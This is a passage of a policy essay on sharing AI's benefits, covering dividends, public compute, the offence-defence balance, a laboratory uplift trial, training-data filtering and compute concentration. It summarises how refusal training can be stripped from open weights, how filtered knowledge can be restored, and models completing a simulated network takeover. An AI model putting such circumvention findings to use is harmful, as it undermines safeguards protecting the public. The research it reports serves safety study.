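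In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), the law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed a much larger grant of $80,000 for every young American who finished high school, funded at first by a 2% tax on wealth. Recipients could spend it on a degree, a business or anything else. Unlike $146, a sum that large would give a young worker the independence Meade wanted.

In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed combining a fund with individual ownership. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value, and every adult citizen would receive money and shares. Because the levy is annual, it would also cover companies founded later, which a one-time transfer would miss. Altman wanted to stop people from selling or borrowing against their future payments, because the poor might otherwise trade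 away a lifetime of income for cash.

### Computing time

Money may be a poor substitute for the technology itself if the technology's owners decide whom to serve. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Altman wondered whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a universal basic income. Everyone would receive a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate, for instance to cancer research.

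Each person's share would be small at first. If the United States had shared out half of the almost 1.1 million leading chips that Abecassis and colleagues counted there, each American would have received about 14 hours a year on one chip, worth $28 at a rental price of $2 an hour. By pooling their hours, the residents of a town of 100,000 could keep about 160 chips running all year, enough to adapt an open model for the town's schools and clinics but far too few to train a leading one.

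A slice of computing power has an advantage over a subscription to one model, because its holder can choose what to run. But Altman described a slice of the capacity used to run OpenAI's own model. That would be managed access with a quota, which the company could withdraw.

Public computing programmes give researchers and small companies an alternative to renting computing power from the largest companies, but users have to apply for time and are not entitled to it.

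| Programme | Size | Who gets time |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, United States | About 600 projects supported by late 2025 | American researchers and teachers, and some small firms with federal grants, who submit proposals for review |
| AI factories, European Union | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | Start-ups and small businesses, free of charge, as well as researchers and larger firms |
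| CalCompute, California | No machines when the 2025 law created it | Undecided; a consortium has to propose rules by January 2027 if the legislature funds its work |

Under the European rules in 2025, a small company could use a fast application route for up to 50,000 chip-hours, or about 23 chips running constantly for three months. Larger requests went through a slower review. Fifty thousand chip-hours is plenty for adapting a model to Estonian law, for example, but the largest training runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

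The NAIRR pilot depends partly on computing time and credits donated by companies, including some that sell AI. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic alone had commitments of $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The public programmes help independent experts stay in the field and check companies' claims, but at their present size they do not give the public a productive asset that could compete with the companies' own.

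### Data that companies cannot buy

Prewitt proposes that people gain a stake more cheaply by pooling data about themselves in trusted organisations, which would bargain for them as a trade union does. Even a company that can afford more chips cannot always buy new data. The organisations would train smaller or open models on the pooled data, and a model with unique data might beat a leading general model in its own field.

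Prewitt's example is a public hospital system that places a whole country's medical records with one such organisation. It builds a medical AI, sells it abroad and returns the income to citizens. He stresses that members could not each set their own terms, because an organisation that had to follow every individual preference could not bargain.

Like labour, this stake gives its holders leverage because they can refuse to supply it. But data is easy to copy, so the organisation would lose most of that leverage after a single leak. It would also hold extremely sensitive information and would itself need outside checks. Prewitt acknowledges that there are hardly any successful precedents.

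### Sharing between countries

The national schemes do little for people in countries without AI companies to tax. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things leading countries could share: the resources to build and run AI, such as computing power; access to finished systems; and the money made from AI. The reasons for sharing include economic development, countries' wish to control their own technology, and diplomacy.

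*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues on moral grounds that everyone bears some of the risk from AI development and so should share the benefits. It adds that many international agreements are exchanges. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for instance, countries that supply plants and other genetic resources can receive a share of the benefits from using them. A country with nothing to offer in exchange would have to rely on the moral argument.

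Such countries could still offer their cooperation. A treaty on dangerous AI needs many signatories, and a promise of technology might persuade them to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses this incentive and cites Dennis and colleagues' suggestion that sharing technology might also benefit leading states by increasing their share of the world market. That motive makes sharing more likely, but a state seeking customers would rather offer subscriptions to its companies' models than help other countries do without them.

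An international body could be less self-interested. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people companies serve poorly. It would pool members' money and work with local businesses and governments to learn what people need.

Altman argued in February 2026 that concentrating advanced AI in one company or country could be dangerous, as Business Today reports. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that month, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that called for wider access to AI, but they did not commit to paying for it. An accompanying charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI was voluntary and did not oblige anyone to provide chips, models or money.

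### Alaska's dividend

The main objection to all these payments is that whoever controls the source can stop them. Alaska's oil-funded dividend has tested this objection. Voters created the state's Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the constitution, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. The dividend is very popular, and in a 1999 advisory vote about 83% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government.

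In 2016, after oil prices collapsed and left Alaska with a huge deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. One current and two former state senators sued, arguing that the law guaranteed the full amount. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them the following year, holding that the dividend had to compete for money in the annual budget like other state programs.

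Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won office in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, but he could not persuade the legislature to do so. By 2025 the fund held more than $89 billion, according to the summary of Sanders's bill, and the dividend was $1,000. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but a dollar then bought about three times as much.

Alaskans could vote, sue and campaign, and they still lost half of their dividend in one year. People with less leverage could lose more. But Alaska's legislators were choosing between dividends and public services, and many residents may have preferred lower dividends to a new income tax. The dividend also continued at a reduced level. Politicians could cut it because only an ordinary law protected it, but they could not spend the fund's principal without another constitutional amendment.

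### Assets that are harder to take back

Economic distributors can reply that people should own something outright. Britain's Child Trust Fund combined promised payments with individual ownership. From 2005, the government put at least £250 into a savings account for each child born since September 2002. A new government stopped the payments for children born after the start of 2011, but children who already had accounts kept them. Taking money from millions of named accounts would have been much harder, politically and legally, than cancelling future grants.

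A different problem with individual ownership is that poor people may sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was wiping out their savings, and many sold the vouchers cheaply or put them into funds that collapsed. Managers and a few businessmen soon controlled much of Russian industry. A ban on sales for some years, like the one that keeps Trump Accounts closed until a child turns 18, would have slowed this, but it would also have stopped people from using the shares when they needed money to resist an employer or official. A reliable income alongside the shares would reduce the pressure to sell.

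People may also own shares in a company without having any influence over it. In November the public bought 1.127 billion ordinary shares in Anthropic at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Holders of ordinary shares together have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven founders control the other 50.1% through a single special share, and a separate trust can appoint and remove most of the board. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of the company, mostly or entirely through shares that carry no votes. Amazon cannot outvote the founders even though its stake is worth more than $150 billion, so a person with one share could not either.

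The shares would have to carry voting rights, and someone would have to vote them as a block. Sanders's plan gives that job to a commission. A mutual fund whose members elected its managers could do it without giving the votes to the government, though most members might not take part. Owners would also need protection against dilution, which shrinks their stake when a company issues new shares. The new shares Anthropic sold in the offering made up roughly 8% of the company, enough to reduce an earlier 5% stake to about 4.6%.

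Foreign owners are also vulnerable because their property depends on another country's courts and government. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. They had a strong reason, but a country that held its stake in AI as American shares would know that the US government could freeze those too.

Chips in a country's own data centre are safer from foreign courts. The country could keep running open models on them during a dispute because nobody abroad could cancel its access. That protection fades as the chips age, usually within several years, if the supplier refuses to sell replacements. It also protects the government that controls the data centre more than it protects the public. A city or university with some of its own chips could offer citizens an alternative, as long as the national government did not seize the chips.

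All these assets depend on somebody to enforce the owner's rights. Courts can usually do that against a company that wants to cut a dividend or dilute small shareholders, but a ruler with a loyal automated army could ignore them. Ownership is therefore a better defence against gradually losing influence than against a coup. People with their own money could pay for lawyers, journalists and campaigns while those could still stop a company or politician from becoming too powerful.

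## Does wider access help attackers or defenders more?

A city with its own chips can run an open model to protect its hospitals, and a criminal with similar chips can run the same model to attack them. Supporters of open release expect this to help defenders more than attackers, while supporters of nonproliferation expect the reverse. The two sides often have different technologies in mind. Developers can send out a patch for a software flaw, which nobody can do for a weakness in the human immune system.

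### A balance that can reverse

A technology's offence-defence balance describes whether it makes attack or defence relatively cheaper. Scholars of war have often expressed this balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a country that has spent $1 million on defence, the ratio is three to one, and defence has the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more, even if the technology stays the same.

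They give the example of a border wall. Invaders can walk around half a wall, so building the other half much more than doubles a country's protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have been safer.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them, and defenders find and repair *D* of them, each side searching at random. Any flaw the attackers find has a *D*/*N* chance of already being repaired, so the expected number they can use is

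*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*).

The table applies this to a system with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard. In the last column, unlike in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders repair only half of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use if defenders repair all they find | If defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.95 |
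| 10 | 0 | 5 |

A tool that lets each side find five flaws instead of one helps attackers, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Going from five to ten helps defenders, because defenders then miss few flaws. But in this model, the balance shifts towards defence only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find.

The timing of access also matters. Suppose a system has ten flaws and a release lets attackers find five of them at random. Attackers can use 2.5 on average if defenders have already repaired five of the ten, but only 0.5 if defenders have repaired nine. This is the reasoning behind Toner's adaptation buffer, the period in which defenders prepare before a capability spreads.

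The model leaves out some important factors. Programmers keep adding new flaws, which helps attackers. But if both sides search with the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more investment will eventually favour defence if four conditions hold. A fully defended point must be almost impossible to break through, the defender must eventually be able to cover every point, attackers must be able to find gaps before then, and the whole attack must fail if it fails at every point. Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors packed into a solid wall around a ship would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, an average of two missiles get through when each side fires 10, rising to 20 when each side fires 100.

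### What people could already do

A model can help an attacker without making an attack any more likely, if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore propose measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Their test has six steps:

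1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" compared seven earlier studies of misuse with its framework for assessing risk and found six incomplete. Those six studies could still be right, but they could not by themselves show that open models had made the world more dangerous.

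Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions when they applied the test to two kinds of misuse. They judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and no evidence had emerged that criminals had successfully used open models this way. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models let non-experts produce them, and victims had already suffered. Many of these models could run on a phone, so it was too late to withdraw them. They recommended acting against models specially adapted to make such images and against the sites that spread the images.

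Their judgement on software flaws is now out of date. It rested on two assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the offence-defence balance would not change dramatically as models improved. The second is much harder to justify after the advances of 2026. The test is still useful because it shows which assumptions to check again.

The risk added by releasing an open model depends heavily on what attackers can already use. RAND, an American research institute, describes open-weight models as already widely distributed and largely uncontrolled. Naam adds that many current cyberattacks come from people who bypass the safeguards on closed commercial models. Another open model about as capable as existing ones would therefore add little risk, but the first to match a much stronger closed model could add a lot, especially if the closed model's safeguards work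 well.

Comparing each release only with the previous one can also hide a large total increase in risk. If each of twenty releases raised the risk by 5%, each increase would look minor, but together they would make the risk more than two and a half times as high. A regulator should therefore also compare each release with a fixed level of risk. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their test is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits and cannot account for unforeseen dangers.

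### Simulated attacks and real repairs

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability by having them try to take over a simulated company network. A complete takeover requires 32 steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed fewer than two on average, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed nearly ten with the same computing budget. In April, the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts with a larger computing budget.

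The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was watching the network for intruders and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The Institute could not tell from this test whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The test is still good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack on a poorly defended company, and many organisations are poorly defended.

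These were closed models. If open models lag by four to seven months, as the Institute estimated in July, open models would have reached the April level between August and November. This projection uses an average lag, so any given open model might be stronger or weaker at this task.

Defenders have also made progress. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview and said that its April release fixed 271 flaws the model had found. A previous release had fixed 22 security flaws with help from an earlier Anthropic model. Firefox has a professional security team and updates itself on most computers, so it comes close to a case where defenders fix everything they find.

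Anthropic said in April that developers had repaired less than 1% of the software flaws its Mythos Preview model had found, partly because the discoveries were very recent. That share should have risen since. But some of the affected programs depend on a few volunteers, and a repair does not protect a hospital until somebody installs it.

Naam expects defenders to win in software in the long run, but he thinks attackers have a temporary advantage because they adopt new tools faster. He concludes that wide access helps by letting defenders everywhere secure their own systems. Hugging Face used an open model to contain the July attack, which supports his conclusion.

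His long-run forecast is plausible, but it applies best to software that a capable team maintains and updates automatically. For an old machine that nobody updates, a better tool for finding security flaws mostly helps the attacker. Openly releasing a strong hacking model would therefore probably help large technology companies and hurt many small organisations, at least until someone else takes over protecting them.

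### A laboratory trial with novices

AI models did very well on written biology tests before anyone had measured their effect on laboratory work at this scale. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Making a virus also requires steady hands, careful technique and the ability to recognise unhealthy cells, none of which a written test measures.

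In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with this practical work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

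Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training and the goal of each task. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

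The trial by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Combining the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the main result, so it warrants more caution.

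Some of the detailed results do suggest that AI helped. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked at a higher rate. But the models often gave wrong answers about DNA and laboratory materials, and people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

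Novices gain much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so the participants were not getting the most out of them.

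Both studies used models from 2025, and later ones are considerably stronger. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI reported that in an experiment with a biosecurity start-up, GPT-5 made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient. These are the developers' own findings, and a better laboratory method is very far from a weapon. But they suggest that trained people may gain more from AI than the Boston novices did.

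The trial's results may also overstate or understate the danger from novices themselves. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process as a single project. A real attacker would find these parts harder, but could take longer than eight weeks and use newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

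### Why bodies are harder to protect than software

A developer can fix a serious software flaw within days and send the fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. Vaccines take much longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and in December Britain authorised the first vaccine to have completed a large trial. That was very fast by historical standards, but by then the virus had killed more than a million people.

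A short delay matters a great deal when a disease spreads exponentially. If an outbreak started with 100 cases and doubled every week, there would be about two million cases by the time a vaccine was ready 100 days later. If masks and clean indoor air slowed the doubling time to three weeks, there would be about 2,700. Buterin's air filters are so valuable because they work before anyone has identified the disease.

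Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later research, but their conditions help explain why these attacks are hard to defend against. A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, so vaccines cannot cover every disease an attacker might choose. Air filters and protective equipment could protect against most airborne diseases, but they would have to be in a large share of buildings before an attack, and few countries have come close to that.

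Wide access also adds much less to defence in biology than in computer security, because fewer defenders need it, while the number of possible attackers grows in both. Every organisation with computers has to defend them, so giving millions of people a tool that finds flaws can improve millions of defences. Far fewer people design vaccines, and everyone else can benefit without using the model, as in Seger and colleagues' drug-discovery example.

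Making a pathogen still takes materials, equipment and practical skill, as the low success rates in Boston show, whereas a successful computer attack can be copied for free. Governments can also ask companies to check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. These barriers give defenders time, but AI that guides a beginner through lab work or operates laboratory robots could lower them.

The case for restricting access is considerably stronger for advanced biological abilities than for most hacking abilities. A biological attack could spread for months before a specific defence was available, and withholding the model from the public hinders biological defenders fairly little. This argument does not depend on Bostrom's hypothesis that some invention will eventually make the devastation of civilisation likely.

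### Removing knowledge before release

Developers could avoid part of this choice if they could release a model that was useful for everything except making weapons. Developers protect closed models partly with separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers. These programs are not part of the weights that developers release for open models, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies as a fundamental difficulty. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can remove that training.

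In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In another version, they used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

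They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters this way and found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, had usually failed within several hundred steps.

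This is a substantial improvement, but the protection has limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it along with a question.
- Every defence O'Brien and colleagues tested failed when they combined further training with supplied information.
- The tests used multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless knowledge related to weapons, which may not reflect what an attacker needs.
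- The models were small and less capable than others of their size. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think assembling good training material may be a bigger obstacle, because it takes money and expertise.

Later work has made removed knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also actively suppressed the unwanted knowledge during training. Restoring it in a model with one billion parameters took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. They tested this on ordinary medical knowledge, not on anything related to weapons.

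*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering the training data reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger models, even though they might be expected to work out what was missing. This early result doesn't justify confidence about a model a thousand times bigger, which could reason its way to facts that a small one can only memorise.

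The same paper describes another approach, in which a developer trains a model to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of its network, then deletes that part before release. The developer could give the complete model to vetted researchers and the other version to everyone, which would make differential access compatible with open weights. But the technique's resistance to tampering was still untested in specialised models of DNA and proteins, which can be dangerous in ways a chatbot is not. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could similarly teach a filtered model the missing material fairly efficiently, while an outsider would find it quite expensive.

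Filtering training data will probably work better for biology than for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues think it suits precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, and a model that lacked it would be of little use to programmers. Filtering also has to be widespread to do much good, because attackers will use an equally capable model released without it.

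### Evidence that would settle the question

For computer security, researchers could measure most of what they need from real events. They could record which models attackers used, how soon after a flaw's discovery the first attack came, and how long it took for most users to install the repair. If losses among small organisations rose after a strong open model was released, and did not fall again within a year or so, that would be good evidence that attackers had gained more. If repairs kept getting faster and losses fell, Naam would have been right. Companies often conceal attacks, so governments would probably have to make reporting mandatory.

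A government could also test whether early access protects the people it is meant for. It could offer an automated repair service to a randomly chosen half of a large group of hospitals, then compare the two groups' losses after one year.

In biology, the data has to come from experiments, because waiting for attacks is not acceptable. A better version of the Boston trial would use current models, last longer, include people with some training and be much larger. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate with 80% probability would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. If even trained people with the best unrestricted models did little better than those with the internet, the case for restricting such models would be much weaker. A large improvement would strengthen that case, especially if it included the tasks that most of the novices failed. Governments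 would also need to show, in realistic exercises, how quickly they could detect and slow an unfamiliar disease.

Evidence is missing on how much it would cost to undo the filtering in a filtered open model as capable as the leading ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists realistic tests of tampering as an unsolved problem. Independent teams could try to restore the missing abilities in a secure setting, then publish the cost but not the method. If that cost stayed well above the cost of getting the same abilities another way, such as by hiring a trained biologist, releasing the model would add little danger.

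## Does access to a model give people real power?

If developers could filter out everything dangerous from a frontier model and publish the rest, anyone could download it, but they would still need machines to run it. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that people may have a choice of several models that all depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. Users' power would also depend on what their opponents could do with the same model.

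### Who has the machines

Abecassis and colleagues say the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The first two figures match May 2025 data on large computing clusters from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Those data are old, and Epoch AI estimated that they covered only 10–20% of the world total, so the shares are approximate. Companies can also rent servers in other countries, so the shares reflect where the machines are, not who uses them.

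Abecassis and colleagues' count of almost 1.1 million leading chips in the United States must be much too low. By December 2025, OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world total had passed 15 million by January 2026. If three quarters of that was in the United States, half of the American share, split equally among residents, would give each person about 145 hours a year on one chip, ten times as much as the lower count implies.

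Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers have wide ranges, partly because Google and Meta also use their chips for other things.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
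| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, roughly 40% of the world total. Epoch AI expects the top developers' share may become much larger within a few years.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and depend on renting the rest.

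The supply of chips is even more concentrated. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip, at 90% in 2023. That figure excludes the chips Google designs for itself. Nvidia and Google both rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. China's main alternative is Huawei, which will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Without foreign memory chips, that could fall to around 1% by 2028.

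Governments can restrict chips much more easily than weights, though not perfectly. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3, the open-weight model at the centre of the American dispute, shows what people can do with weights alone. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, confirms that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores most of them as 4-bit numbers. There are eight bits in a byte, so the weights take up

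2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The true figure is a little higher. Each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scaling number, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight and brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* also lists several parts of the model that Moonshot does not compress to 4 bits. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, gives a total of about 1.56 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the memory of an ordinary laptop.

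Most of K3's parameters belong to 896 "experts", sections of the network that specialise during training. The model selects 16 of them for each token, so it computes with only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. It still has to keep all 2.8 trillion available because the next token may need different experts.

This design favours large operators. Someone running K3 for themselves alone pays for memory that is mostly idle, while a company with thousands of simultaneous users can keep nearly all of it in use and split the cost among them. The table assumes that each Nvidia B300 chip rents for $5 an hour.

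| Way to use K3 | Cost or equipment | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written | Full speed, on Moonshot's terms |
| A second-hand server | At least 1.56 terabytes of ordinary memory | Slow answers for one person |
| Eight B300 chips | About $350,000 a year | Enough memory to hold the model and serve a small group |
| 64 B300 chips | About $2.8 million a year | The smallest installation Moonshot recommends |

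The second-hand option comes from *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post by a user who wanted to avoid a cluster costing more than $100,000. The proposed server has 16 channels of an older type of memory, which delivers at most about 410 gigabytes a second. K3 must read at least 52 gigabytes of weights for each token, so it could write no more than eight tokens a second from that memory alone. That is fast enough for a conversation, but a programming job that needed a million tokens would take about a day and a half. Adding a graphics card would speed this up somewhat.

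A university, a city or a medium-sized company could therefore run K3 at full speed without anyone's permission, which would make it substantially more independent. A household could not, but it could run a much smaller model.

Even Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching K3 because it was short of computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

### The same model on more machines

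Two people with the same model weights can get different results if one uses more computing, because many recent models do better when they run longer on a problem. *Scaling inference* describes how o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, gained about the same number of points on a mathematics competition with each tenfold increase in computing time. If the first tenfold increase raised a score from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% would take a hundred times the original computing. A rich user can therefore buy better answers to a hard question, but each improvement costs more than the last.

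Money buys much more when the work consists of many separate tasks. A data centre with a thousand times as many chips can inspect a thousand times as many programs for security flaws, or read a thousand times as many private messages. The leverage argument is mainly about work of this kind. A ruler would need to run huge numbers of copies of a model to replace an army or a civil service, and having the model's weights does not provide the chips to run them.

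In December 2025, OpenAI's machines were equivalent to roughly 11,000 of the 64-chip installations that Moonshot recommends, assuming a B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Each can handle many conversations at once. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball predicts that within a year or two, each leading developer's effective workforce will grow from thousands of people to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI systems.

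Extra computing does not always improve results. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The models started from a version that people had already improved many times, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The test dates from spring 2026, and later models may do better, but it suggests that a large budget cannot fully make up for a lack of good ideas.

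How much power a model gives someone therefore depends on what they need it for. Hugging Face needed to analyse one attack, and an open model was good enough. A local newspaper that wants to check a city's accounts needs only one copy of a capable model, and it is no worse off if the city runs a thousand copies. But when two sides compete directly, as in an election campaign or a price war, the side with more computing power can do more of whatever works. Open weights protect people against losing access much better than they protect them against a determined opponent with a data centre.

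*All Watched Over* compares today's AI with the giant computers of the 1960s, which cheap personal computers later displaced, but argues that AI is unlikely to follow the same path by itself, because developers have made it more intelligent by using ever larger data centres. The comparison is only partly right, since, as Toner argues, any fixed level of ability soon needs a much smaller machine. This trend helps people who need only that level, but not those who have to keep up with a rival.

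### Cheaper tokens, bigger bills

Falling prices could make more computing available to people who own none. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of companies developing such models rose from 9 to 47. Over three years, the number of companies offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight, and each typically kept that position for only a few months. The market for models is therefore more competitive than the market for chips, although nearly all the leading models are American or Chinese.

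Bills can rise even when the price per token falls, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than chatbots. If the price per token drops by 80% but a task takes twenty times as many tokens, the task costs four times as much.

AI use can grow quickly, as it has among OpenAI's own staff. The median researcher there used about $50 worth of AI a day in April 2026 and about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median reached $2,400 a day by October, when the heaviest tenth of users consumed at least $23,000 a day. These figures use list prices, which overstate OpenAI's computing costs, but an outsider would have to pay close to these prices. At $2,400 a day, an outsider would spend about $600,000 over 250 working days.

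Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons a user's AI bill might rise. Users may be giving AI larger jobs that would have cost even more to give to a person, which helps small firms. Or they may be spending more on AI relative to the human cost of the same job, which gives an advantage to whoever can afford it. OpenAI's spending figures do not separate the two. If most of the increase came from larger jobs, falling prices would still be spreading useful capacity, even while the richest users pulled ahead.

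### What a four-month lag is worth

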